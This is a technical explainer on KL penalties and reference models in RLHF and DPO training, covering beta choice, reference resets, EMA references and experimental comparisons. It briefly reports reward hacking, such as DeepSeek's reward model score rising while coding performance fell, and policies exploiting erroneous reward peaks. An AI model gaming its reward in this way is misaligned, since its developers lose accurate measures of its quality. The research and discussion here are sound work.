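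At β = 0.1 this ceiling is close to 100%, yet learning can still stall, because the KL penalty applies to changes in wording and layout for as long as they last. Meanwhile, the reward provides less training signal, because most responses to familiar prompts already score well. The gradient from the penalty can eventually cancel the gradient from the reward, which is roughly what happened in the second stage of Skywork-OR1's training.

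One response is to lower β during the run. Ackermann and colleagues kept the SFT model as the reference and divided β by the current round number. This clearly improved on a constant β, but resetting the reference worked even better.

If the SFT model is weak, a good answer can be so unlikely under it that the answer's higher reward doesn't outweigh the KL penalty. Suppose an excellent answer is a billion times less likely under the SFT model than a mediocre one and scores one unit higher. The optimal policy gives the excellent answer a higher probability only if the KL coefficient β is below about 0.048, and even then training has to sample the answer before it can reinforce it.

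Huang and colleagues report that when they continued a maths run from its best checkpoint with a KL penalty towards the original base model, performance deteriorated rapidly. They mention this only briefly, and a base model is a worse reference than most SFT models, but one would expect this result when a penalty pulls an improved policy back towards its starting point.

### The reference inside the DPO loss

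In DPO the reference is part of the loss, so developers can't remove it by setting a coefficient to zero. For a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( policy(preferred) / reference(preferred) ) − log( policy(rejected) / reference(rejected) ) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. Let a model's margin be its log probability for the preferred response minus its log probability for the rejected one. The loss then simplifies to

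loss = −log σ( β · ( policy margin − reference margin ) )

and training adjusts the policy's margin with a strength proportional to

weight = σ( −β · ( policy margin − reference margin ) )

The weight depends on how far the policy has improved on the reference, whether or not it now ranks the pair correctly. Yuan and colleagues give an example with β at 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1. The policy has improved by 2, so the weight has fallen to 0.12, but the policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. They call this premature satisfaction. Without the reference margin, the weight would be 0.73. A β of 1 is unusually large for DPO, but margins over whole responses can be tens of nats, and a β of 0.1 with margins of −30 and −10 gives the same weight.

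This behaviour follows from the KL penalty, not from a mistake in DPO's derivation. If nine labelers in ten would choose the preferred response, the loss is lowest when β times the increase in margin over the reference equals ln 9, or about 2.2. With β at 0.1, the policy's margin should end 22 nats above the reference's. A pair that starts at −30 should end at −8, still heavily in favour of the wrong response. With β at 0.01, the target increase is 220 nats and the ranking reverses.

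Reference models often give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Yuan and colleagues measured this margin on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, using three references built on Llama 3 8B. Even the best reference, which had already been through preference training, ranked about 45% of the pairs wrongly. Length is probably part of the reason. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response, so a long preferred answer tends to rank below a short rejected one.

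The proposed remedy, HyPO, replaces the reference margin with zero when it is negative and keeps the ordinary DPO loss for pairs that the reference ranks correctly. With identical settings, the policy ranked 60.4% of test pairs correctly under HyPO, compared with 55.9% under DPO. HyPO's responses won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's.

The paper's headline result, a 41.2% average relative improvement over DPO, comes from combining this change with a stronger reference and an extra margin that every pair has to clear. On Llama 3 models, the full method gained 8.9 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with its own. Without the two additions it gained 4.7, so the change to the loss accounts for about half of the gain. A drawback of HyPO is that when a label is wrong and the reference is right about the pair, it pushes harder towards the wrong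 answer than DPO does.

### How strong the DPO penalty should be

A simpler way to correct misranked pairs is to lower β. Liu and colleagues tried this on two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, the Mistral-based one behind Zephyr and Tulu 2, using each model as the reference for its own training. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores and the share of validation pairs that the policy ranked correctly.

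| β | Mistral, score | Mistral, pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2, score | Tulu 2, pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Degenerate text | 68.0% |

The best values of β were 0.01 and 0.02, five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 in the published recipes. For Tulu 2, halving β from its best value made the model worse than it was before DPO, and halving it again produced degenerate text. Ranking accuracy kept rising as β fell, so it is a poor way to tell when the penalty is too weak.

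Liu and colleagues traced the damage to individual tokens. As β fell, more tokens had extreme changes in probability, some by a factor of about 22,000. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-response marker lost the most probability, so outputs became longer. A penalty on the whole response does little to prevent this, because a few positions can change greatly without making the total large.

Removing the reference from the DPO loss is equivalent to replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. In tests on the Mistral model, the best score without a reference was 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and the responses were twice as long. Other reference-free losses do better. SimPO, which divides log probabilities by response length, beat DPO in all four of Yuan's main set-ups. A loss without a reference needs some other restraint, and controlling for length seems to be an effective one.

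### Using a stronger model as the reference

The reference can be a different model from the one the policy starts from. Liu and colleagues used either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, which scores 34.40.

| Policy | Itself as reference | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
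| Tulu 2 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Each figure is the best across several values of β. For each policy, the reference that helped was the one from its own family (Tulu 2 builds on Llama 2), and the best β with that reference was 1.0, far higher than before. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only when it is similar enough to the policy, but they tested only two policies and two references, which is thin evidence. The Tulu 2 gain of 0.7 points could easily be noise on a test of about 800 prompts. The Mistral gain is convincing, but the trained policy only matched its reference, so a developer with access to the stronger model could have started from it instead.

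### Adjusting β or adding references

A fixed reference can also work with a β that varies between examples. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) choose β separately for each preference pair. Their method estimates how the policy would behave with a slightly higher or lower β by shrinking or extending the difference between its raw token scores and the reference's. It lowers β for a pair if the preferred response's lead grows steadily as β falls, and raises β if the lead grows as β rises. This needs no extra passes through either model, because computing the loss already produces both models' scores. Lee and colleagues report better results on chatbot benchmarks than β-DPO, which adjusts β for a whole batch.

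Developers worried about the gaps in one SFT model can penalise distance from several reference models. How the references are combined matters more than how many there are. Suppose two equally weighted references give a response probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001. The usual reverse KL combines them by their geometric mean, which is about 0.007 before normalisation. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* shows that the forward KL leads instead to the ordinary average, which is about 0.25 here. With the reverse KL, a good answer that the SFT model almost never gives therefore remains unlikely under the combined reference, even if a second model often gives it.

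*Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) combines several references in a single DPO loss, using a harmonic mean as an approximation. This is stricter still, giving 0.0002 in the same example. A simpler alternative is to compute a separate DPO loss for each reference and average them. According to the paper, the blended loss corrects a pair faster when the policy's implied reward is wrong relative to every reference, and pushes less when it is already right. The references must also be weighted, which is the subject of *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025). Each added reference takes more time and memory because it has to score every response.

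### Training on samples from the reference

Huang and colleagues developed ARMOR, which uses the reference policy to generate some of the training data, to address a kind of overoptimisation that occurs even when a program checks the answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, peaked and then fell.

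Training resumed from the best checkpoint, with a KL penalty that used this checkpoint as the reference. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1.0 prevented it, but the policy stopped improving.

Their explanation is that the reverse KL penalizes forgetting only lightly. Suppose the reference solves a problem by two methods equally often and the policy keeps only one. The reverse KL is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.07 units of reward. The forward KL is infinite because the policy gives the second method zero probability. In their runs, a larger β sharply reduced the reverse KL but had much less effect on the forward KL, which fits this account.

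ARMOR drops the penalty and adds one correct response from the reference to every group of responses that the policy learns from. It skips problems for which the reference produces no correct response. It also changes the probability ratio that PPO-style algorithms clip, by blending the reference's probability into both the current policy's and the rollout policy's:

ratio = ( α · policy + (1 − α) · reference ) / ( α · rollout policy + (1 − α) · reference )

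The blend allows larger updates on tokens that are likely under the reference. For example, a token might have a probability of 0.1 under the rollout policy and 0.5 under the reference. With a clipping range of 0.2 and an α of 0.8, ordinary clipping stops rewarding increases in the token's probability above 0.12, while the blended ratio rewards them up to 0.145.

Two hundred further steps with ARMOR raised the model's average on three maths benchmarks from 40.6% to 45.8%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, 220 steps raised the average from 45.6% to 54.3%. The team chose checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores and included that benchmark in the average, which inflates the result, but scores on the other two also rose. With QAE, a different training algorithm, the gain in maths was only 1.7 points, and scores on general knowledge and science fell slightly.

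The samples from the reference kept training stable, but with the ordinary ratio it levelled off at a lower score. With the blended ratio alone, accuracy rose at first and later collapsed. Generating the extra samples requires additional computation.

These results support anchoring a run to a checkpoint known to be good, though here that checkpoint was a model trained with reinforcement learning, not an SFT model. ARMOR beat continued DAPO training even with a fixed reference, but it reached higher accuracy when the team reset the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps.

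## Updating the reference during training

Huang and colleagues got better results when they reset the reference every 80 to 160 steps, but other teams use very different schedules. Some replace the reference two or three times in a whole project, some replace it every few hundred steps, and some shift it by 1% at a time. The update only copies or averages weights, but developers usually change other things at the same time, such as the data, the reward model or the optimiser's state, which makes it hard to tell what the new reference contributed.

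### A new reference for every round

Projects that collect feedback in several rounds can replace the reference at the start of each one:

1. Copy the current policy into the reference and freeze the copy.
2. Sample responses from the current policy and have people or a judge model compare them.
3. Retrain the reward model on the new comparisons.
4. Train the policy with a KL penalty towards the frozen copy.
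5. Return to step 1.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) used this procedure for three rounds. Training started from Alpaca-7B, an SFT model, which was also the reference in the first round. Each later round used the model from the previous round as its reference. β was 0.1 in all three rounds.

Their method has two learned scores. A reward model rates helpfulness and a cost model rates harm, and training maximises helpfulness while holding the average cost below a limit. A multiplier λ, which rises when the average cost is over the limit, sets how heavily cost counts. The code subtracts half of the KL penalty from the reward, adds the other half to the cost, and divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. Working this through gives

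(reward − λ · cost) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) · log-ratio

so a listed β of 0.1 acts as a coefficient of 0.05 on the combined score, whatever the value of λ. Anyone comparing this β with one from another project needs to halve it first.

The overall restraint on the policy also weakened from round to round, although β stayed the same. Training included a supervised loss on Alpaca-7B's fine-tuning data. This loss pulls the policy towards the same examples however often the reference changes. Dai and colleagues lowered its coefficient from 8 in the first round to 2 in the second and 1 in the third.

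The data and the scoring models changed as well. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model with adversarial prompts and added the kinds that exposed new weaknesses. The latest model then wrote responses, crowdworkers labelled them, and the team trained new reward and cost models. The team also tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3, starting with the second round. Human evaluators found that the procedure made the model more helpful and less harmful, but with this many changes, the result doesn't show how much the moving reference contributed.

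The iterative version of GRPO in DeepSeekMath follows the same outline with fewer changes. After each round, it continues training the existing reward model on responses from the latest policy, mixed with 10% of the earlier data.

In iterative DPO, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, and a person, judge or existing reward model picks a better and a worse one. DPO then trains on the new pairs, a step that doesn't need a reward model. The current policy usually serves as both the starting point and the reference for this training.

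New pairs are important here because copying the policy into the reference makes their margins equal, which resets every pair's weight in the DPO loss to 0.5, including pairs the policy has already learned. In the earlier example, with nine labelers in ten agreeing and β at 0.1, the target is a 22-nat increase in the margin, and after a reset it is another 22 nats for the same pair. Three rounds on the same pairs would therefore aim for a margin 66 nats above the SFT model's. That target would be right only if 99.9% of labelers agreed, but the labels record 90% agreement.

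By the end of a long round, the policy may be writing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and neither the labels nor the reference will be updated until the next round begins. Very short rounds weaken the penalty, and they waste labelling effort because the new responses barely differ from the previous batch. A moving reference also adds up the rewards from all rounds, so a mistake in Safe RLHF's first cost model would still influence the third round, even though the team had trained a new cost model by then.

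### Resets on a fixed schedule

A reset doesn't have to wait for new data. Developers can also replace the reference in the middle of a run:

1. Copy the starting policy into the reference.
2. Train with a constant β.
3. After a set number of steps, or when scores on held-out problems stop improving, copy the current policy into the reference.
4. If desired, clear the optimiser's running averages.
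5. Continue from step 2 with the same reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports using a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replacing the reference every 400 steps in three runs: R1-Zero, the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, and a comparison run on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so it used 26 references, including the base model it started from.

In these runs, one step is a gradient update on 512 responses. The rollout policy generates 8,192 responses at a time, enough for 16 steps. Each reference stays in place for 25 of these batches, or 400 steps. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the whole run.

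The paper justifies updating the reference because a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, but it doesn't compare the 400-step interval with other intervals or with a fixed reference. The R1-Zero result shows that a run with regular reference updates can succeed with rule-based rewards, but not that the updates were necessary.

The low learning rate, large batches and reliable rewards probably did more to keep these runs stable than the KL penalty or clipping. The KL coefficient was very small, and the first stage of R1 used a clipping range of 10, compared with 0.2 in many PPO set-ups. With that range, the objective rewards increases in a token's probability until it reaches eleven times its value under the rollout policy, and it never stops rewarding decreases. DeepSeek's team found that a low clipping range cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt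 performance, while a high one could make training unstable.

DeepSeek was much more careful with learned rewards. The second reinforcement learning stage of R1 lasted 1,700 steps, but the team added general instructions and preference-based rewards only for the last 400, because longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one example, the helpfulness reward model's score kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. If this stage still replaced the reference every 400 steps, the reference changed only once while the reward models were in use. DeepSeek therefore limited overoptimisation by using these rewards for fewer steps rather than by holding the reference fixed.

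Between the two stages, the team also sampled solutions from the first-stage policy, kept only the correct ones, and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. They then fine-tuned the original base model on about 600,000 of these samples and about 200,000 examples of other kinds. The second stage started from this new SFT model.

A reset copies the whole policy into the reference, including unwanted habits, whereas this approach lets developers filter out the faults they can detect. It requires another round of supervised fine-tuning, but that doesn't necessarily take much compute. Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero.

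### Resets when progress stops

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a long-training recipe, known as ProRL, in which an NVIDIA team reset the reference when they judged that training needed it. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that could already reason at length, and trained it on about 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a KL coefficient of 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's, and trained for about 16,000 GPU hours.

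The team tracked scores on a validation set and did what they call a hard reset when the scores fell sharply or stopped improving. This replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy and reinitialises the optimiser. The final recipe has eight runs, each continuing from the one before.

| Run | What the team changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Started with four of the five kinds of problem and a limit of about 8,000 tokens | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
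| 2 | Hard reset, with the same set-up | Scores improved again while response length stayed steady |
| 3 | Added instruction-following data | Responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated answers without stopping |
| 4 and 5 | Penalised responses that didn't end properly | Responses became slightly shorter and scores later levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | Two hard resets, and 32 responses per prompt instead of 16 | Scores and response length rose |
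| 8 | Raised the limit to about 16,000 tokens and returned to 16 responses | Small gains on hard maths and larger ones elsewhere |

The introduction gives average improvements over the starting model of 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in coding, 54.8% on logic puzzles, 25.1% in science and 18.1% in instruction following. The results section instead gives 15.7% in maths, 25.9% in science and 22.0% in instruction following. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model kept putting its answers in a box when the prompt asked for tags, and training easily corrected this.

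Run 2 provides the best evidence for the reset because it kept the data and settings of run 1. When the team extended run 1 without a reset, the validation score on Codeforces dropped sharply, whereas scores in run 2 continued to improve. So the hard reset helped, but it replaced both the reference policy and the optimiser state, and the new optimiser state could account for some or all of the benefit.

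The optimiser NVIDIA used, AdamW, keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and makes smaller updates when the second average is large. With the usual settings, an old gradient's contribution to the average of squares takes about 700 steps to halve. A burst of large gradients can therefore shrink updates for hundreds of steps, and clearing the averages removes that effect whichever model is the reference. *Scaling Up RL* doesn't include the two tests needed to separate the explanations: one that clears the averages but keeps the old reference, and one that resets the reference but keeps the averages. Its ablations cover sampling temperature, clipping, the choice of prompts and ways to preserve entropy, including the KL penalty. They provide evidence for having a reference but not for resetting it.

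The team's explanation is that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as the policy moves away from the reference, leaving less room for useful updates. This is plausible even with a coefficient of 0.0001, because the recipe puts the k3 estimate in the loss, and k3 can become enormous on rare tokens. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.00005 and the reference gives it 0.5. The ratio is 10,000, so even after multiplication by 0.0001, the penalty pulls on that token about as hard as a typical advantage does. A batch of long responses can contain a million tokens or more, enough for such cases to occur regularly. The spikes in KL that the team observed fit this explanation.

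If this explanation is correct, resetting the reference helps because it brings every ratio back to 1. A better estimate of the KL would also remove the spikes while keeping the original reference.

If the reference is reset only when scores fall, the policy may already have picked up the fault that lowered them, and copying the policy makes that fault part of the new reference. In run 3, responses grew longer because the model repeated itself. After a reset, the reference would have repeated itself too, so the penalty would have discouraged the policy from stopping. The team dealt with the repetition by changing the reward. It is safer to copy the last checkpoint with good scores into both the policy and the reference, as Huang and colleagues did when they resumed training from their best checkpoint.

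### A reference that follows the policy

Zhang and Ba avoid sudden changes with an EMA reference:

1. Copy the starting policy into the reference.
2. Sample responses and update the policy, with a KL penalty towards the reference and β at 0.001.
3. After every ten iterations, set each reference weight to 0.99 times its old value plus 0.01 times the policy's.
4. Return to step 2.

One iteration covers one batch of rollouts and all the updates the policy makes on it. Each update of the reference keeps 99% of the old weights, so half of the original model's contribution remains after about 690 iterations. In a long run, the reference behaves like an average of policies about 1,000 iterations old. It changes more slowly than DeepSeek's reference, which is never more than 400 gradient updates old. In a run of only 300 iterations, 74% of the reference would still come from the starting model, so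 it would differ little from a fixed reference.

Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced WARP in 2024, a larger procedure that includes an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy as the reference. WARP trains several policies from the same starting weights, each with its own EMA reference, and merges them. It then averages the merged model with the starting weights and begins the next iteration from the result. This averaging moves the policy partway back to its starting point and offsets some of the drift that an EMA reference permits, a correction that developers lose if they copy only the EMA reference.

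Noukhovitch and colleagues' Elastic Reset (2023) also keeps an average of the policy's weights, but it periodically resets the policy to that average instead of using the average as the reference. "Reset" therefore means something different here than it does above.

### When an EMA reference is stable

Changing the reference while the policy moves towards or away from it could make training oscillate. Zhang and Ba derive a condition for avoiding this. Let the lag be the difference between the policy's weights and the reference's, measured along one direction in the space of weights. If the reference updates at every step, then

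next lag = (η − αβλ) · lag + α · g

where α is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the reward in that direction, and λ measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a change in that direction. (Formally, λ is an eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix.) The first term shrinks the old lag, partly because the reference catches up and partly because the penalty pulls the policy back. The second term adds new movement from the reward.

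The lag settles if the factor η − αβλ is between −1 and 1 in every direction. It can't exceed 1, so the only danger is that a strong penalty makes it too negative. The condition is therefore

αβλ_max < 1 + η

where λ_max is the largest λ. If αβλ_max is no larger than η, the lag approaches its final value smoothly. Between η and 1 + η, the penalty overcorrects and the lag swings back and forth before it settles. Above 1 + η, the swings grow.

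For example, suppose αβλ_max is 1.5. With η at 0.99, the factor is −0.51, so each swing is about half the size of the last. With η at 0.3, the factor is −1.2 and training diverges. So moving the reference faster makes a strong penalty less stable, but the limit on αβλ_max only falls from just under 2 when the reference is nearly fixed to 1 when it copies the policy at every step. Developers can estimate an upper bound on λ_max by sampling responses and averaging the squared length of the gradient of each response's log probability.

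Meeting this condition doesn't prevent drift, because the policy and the reference can still move away from the SFT model together. The derivation assumes that the gradient and the model's sensitivity change very slowly and that training uses plain gradient steps. Zhang and Ba train with Adam, which rescales every step, so the formula is a better guide to how the settings interact than to their exact values.

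### What the EMA reference contributes

Zhang and Ba's method, EMA-PG, combines an EMA reference with the top-k estimate of the KL. Their main results use both, but their experiments on answering questions with a search engine also include a run with the EMA reference and the ordinary k3 estimate. The table gives accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with results for the top-k forward KL in the last column.

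| Test | GRPO | With EMA reference | With EMA reference and top-k KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 42.1% | 46.8% | 49.3% |
| TriviaQA | 58.3% | 62.4% | 62.7% |
| PopQA | 41.3% | 44.5% | 46.4% |
| HotpotQA | 29.7% | 34.5% | 45.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.4% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| Musique | 6.6% | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| Bamboogle | 12.8% | 19.4% | 34.7% |
| Average | 31.2% | 34.8% | 42.3% |

On HotpotQA, the test highlighted in the abstract, accuracy rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. The EMA reference accounts for 4.8 points of that 16.1-point gain, and the new estimate for 11.3. On average across the seven tests, the EMA reference accounts for about a third of the gain.

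The EMA reference's share of the improvement depends on the kind of question. On the first three tests, which contain general questions, it alone produced nearly three quarters of the total improvement. On the other four, which require the model to combine several facts, it produced less than a quarter, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA it made almost no difference. The top-k forward runs also used half the learning rate of the others, so the last column doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the estimate.

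The effect of the EMA reference is harder to isolate in the maths results. Zhang and Ba used 40,000 problems to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA's team had trained. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, was 44.6% before training, 50.8% with GRPO and 53.9% with EMA-PG. The average over six tests rose from 43.0% to 50.3% with GRPO and 52.8% with EMA-PG. Zhang and Ba credit the EMA reference with the improvement over GRPO, but their table has no results for the EMA reference alone.

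EMA-PG also raised the proportion of maths problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks often lowers this proportion even as single-attempt accuracy rises, because the policy concentrates on fewer approaches. The improvement on both measures suggests that EMA-PG preserved some of the variety in the model's approaches.

Zhang and Ba also tried several values of η on the search tasks, using the top-k estimate, and found that 0.99 did better than a fixed reference for both directions of the KL. They found that some penalty was necessary, because training collapsed without one when they updated all of the model's weights. The EMA reference therefore seems to give a moderate benefit on these tasks, and developers who adopt only one part of the method would gain more from the top-k estimate than from the EMA reference.

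### Using the rollout policy as the reference

If the reference changes often enough, it becomes the rollout policy. Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model, this way. At the start of each iteration, the current policy becomes the reference and also generates that iteration's responses. The penalty is proportional to the square of each response's log-ratio, which is the k2 estimate applied to whole responses. The team also reset the optimiser's state each time, reasoning that a new reference creates a new optimisation problem.

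A KL penalty toward the latest iterate serves much the same purpose as PPO's clipping. As after any reset of the reference, the penalty has no effect until the policy changes, so it matters only if training makes several updates on the same batch, or if the responses come from an older policy because sampling and training run at the same time.

Using the latest iterate as the reference is most useful when training reuses each batch many times, since the reward estimates for a batch become less reliable as the policy moves away from the model that generated it. Limiting the total distance from the SFT model as well requires a second penalty.

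### How often to update

Zhang and Ba's equation for the lag also allows a rough comparison of update schedules. Setting η to 1 represents a fixed reference, and setting the lag to zero at regular intervals represents resets. Suppose the reward pushes the policy in one direction with constant force and αβλ is 0.01. The table shows how fast the policy moves in that direction over the long run, compared with training without a penalty.

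| Reference | Speed relative to no penalty |
|---|---|
| Reset after every step | 100% |
| Reset every 16 steps | 93% |
| Reset every 100 steps | 63% |
| Reset every 400 steps | 25% |
| Reset every 1,600 steps | 6% |
| EMA, η = 0.9 | 91% |
| EMA, η = 0.99 | 50% |
| EMA, η = 0.999 | 9% |
| Fixed | 0% |

With very frequent resets, the penalty hardly slows changes to the policy, and the small KL in the logs can make this hard to notice, as in the earlier example with three responses.

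When resets are rare, the policy spends most of its time close to the limit set by the current reference. With an interval of 1,600 steps, the policy covers 98% of the distance to that limit in the first 400 steps, then barely moves until the next reset. A developer would see a sudden improvement after each reset, followed by a plateau. NVIDIA's plateaus look similar, although the optimiser may have caused those.

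An EMA reference spreads the same movement evenly across updates. If η is too low, the penalty has almost no effect, and if it is too high, training stalls nearly as much as with a fixed reference. Zhang and Ba's schedule moves the reference by 1% every ten iterations, which is close to the row for η = 0.999 if each iteration makes one update.

These figures depend on αβλ as well as on the interval. If β is ten times smaller, αβλ falls to 0.001, and a reset every 400 steps lets the policy move at 82% of full speed instead of 25%. An interval that worked in one project can be far too short or too long in another with a different β or learning rate. λ also varies between directions, so the penalty may hold back changes that strongly affect the output but barely limit other changes. No single interval therefore suits every part of the model.

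### Settings in open libraries

TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, can update the reference in both its GRPO and DPO trainers. `sync_ref_model` turns updates on, `ref_model_sync_steps` sets the interval, and `ref_model_mixup_alpha` sets how much of the new reference comes from the current policy. The settings follow TR-DPO, a 2024 variant of DPO that updates the reference during training.

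The mixing value, `ref_model_mixup_alpha`, equals 1 − η, so an η of 0.99 corresponds to a value of 0.01, and a value of 1 gives a full reset. Entering 0.99 to get a slow average will instead replace almost the entire reference at every update. The GRPO trainer also needs a β above zero, because it doesn't load a reference when β is zero.

Open-instruct has similar options for GRPO. `ref_policy_update_freq` sets the number of steps between updates, and `alpha` again sets the current policy's share.

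In a library without such options, developers can stop the run, save the policy, and start a new run that loads the saved weights as both the policy and the reference. Unless they also load the saved optimiser state, this resets the optimiser along with the reference, as in NVIDIA's hard reset.

Restarting a training run can reset the reference by accident. Training code often creates the reference from the policy's starting weights. If a run with a fixed reference crashes and someone restarts it with the latest checkpoint as the starting model, that checkpoint becomes the new reference and the reported KL drops to zero. To keep the original reference, the developer has to specify the SFT model's weights separately.

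## Does updating the reference do more than weakening the penalty?

In the idealised algebra, updating the reference every round for i rounds is equivalent to keeping it fixed and using a coefficient of β/i, so developers could skip the updates and choose a smaller β. The equivalence may not hold in practice, because real rounds stop early and a neural network's training path can affect the final policy. A fair test would compare updating the reference with keeping it fixed at the best β, and would judge the results by something other than the proxy reward.

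### Summaries scored by a gold reward model

Ackermann and colleagues ran this test on TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation task from Stiennon's project. As in Gao's experiments, a larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. It labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries, and the team trained a proxy reward model on the labels. They then trained four policies with Dr. GRPO, either keeping the SFT model as the reference or resetting the reference every 200 gradient steps. The table shows each policy's win rate against the reference summaries, as judged by the gold model.

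| Policy | SFT model | Fixed reference | With resets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% | +15.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% | +7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% | +16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% | −0.5 |

Three of the four models show large gains. In both families the larger model gains less, and the larger Qwen model doesn't gain at all. Two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect that a model with 70 billion parameters would benefit.

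Poor tuning of the fixed penalty doesn't seem to explain the Pythia results. For Pythia 1B, the team tried coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08 without resets and from 0.2 to 0.4 with them. After five rounds, the coefficients used with resets correspond to fixed ones of 0.04 to 0.08, so the two searches covered nearly the same range. No fixed coefficient matched the gold scores achieved with resets. The paper doesn't list the ranges tried for the Qwen models on this task, so it is harder to judge whether poor tuning explains their results.

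One pair of runs tests the formula directly. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should match a fixed coefficient of 0.06. The team compared the runs at step 1,200, when the run with resets had finished its sixth round, so the exact match would have been 0.05, a small difference. The proxy rewards were similar, as the formula predicts, but the policy trained with resets wrote better summaries, as measured by a clearly higher gold reward. This is the best evidence that resets do something a weaker penalty doesn't.

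Dividing β by the round number closed only part of the gap. Ackermann and colleagues think this is because the schedule doesn't keep the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, whereas a new reference does. The remaining gap also counts against the NVIDIA team's explanation for ProRL, that resets help by stopping the KL term from dominating the loss, because a smaller β would do that too.

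### The argument from flat peaks

Ackermann and colleagues explain the effect of resetting the reference by the shape of the proxy reward. At a sharp peak, a few odd responses score far above their neighbours, whereas small changes to a response barely alter its score at a flat one. They argue that sharp peaks are often errors in the reward model and that resets lead training away from them.

The argument begins with the policy's weights. Gradient descent has a known bias towards places where the gradient is small, which tend to be flat, and this bias acts mainly late in a round, after the reward has levelled off. The paper then shows that, under certain assumptions, a peak that is flat in the weights is also flat in the responses, so neighbouring responses get similar proxy rewards. The last step links this to accuracy. Suppose the true rewards of two responses a distance δ apart can differ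 by at most Lδ. If the reward model scores such a pair more than K apart, and K is larger than Lδ, it must be wrong about them, and

excess loss ≥ 2 · ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² · P

Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The excess loss measures how much worse the proxy predicts preferences than the true reward would, and P is the probability that two responses from the policy form such a pair. With Lδ at 0.5 and K at 4, people would choose the better response at most 62% of the time, but the proxy predicts they would choose it more than 98% of the time. The excess loss is then at least 0.26 · P.

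The proof's assumptions fit language models poorly. It covers policies that choose a point in a continuous space and add Gaussian noise, and it needs a measure of distance between responses under which true quality changes gradually. Text has no obvious measure of this kind, since adding "not" to a summary or changing one digit in an answer can make it wrong. The paper acknowledges this, and also that a peak can be flat and still be wrong. For example, a reward model's bias toward long answers is probably a gentle slope, so avoiding sharp peaks would not correct it.

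The measurements support this account better than the proof does. In a Pythia 1B run with resets, the gradient spiked at the start of each round while the reward climbed, then shrank once the reward had levelled off. Sharpness, measured as the largest drop in reward across 32 small random changes to the weights, fell with the gradient. The reward model's error on the policy's current summaries also fell, so each new round began with a more accurate reward. Longer rounds gave a better trade-off between gold score and KL, but the team settled on 200 steps per round because 400 took too much compute. On this view, NVIDIA resets too early by doing so when progress stalls, because the gradient shrinks most after the stall.

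But flatness and accuracy moved together within one kind of run, which doesn't prove that flatness caused the accuracy. The same paper also tested gradient regularisation, which targets flat regions directly. In ablations with Pythia 1B on TL;DR, it reached 58.4% at best, compared with 62.2% for the fixed KL penalty and 78.1% for resets. Those ablations used one seed each, and the paper doesn't report their length. Still, if flatness were the main reason resets work, a method that targets it directly should have done better.

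### What else could explain the gap

The penalty itself may be partly responsible. Ackermann and colleagues put the TRL library's standard KL estimate in the loss, which gives roughly the gradient of the forward KL. The β/i equivalence holds for the reverse KL but not for the forward KL.

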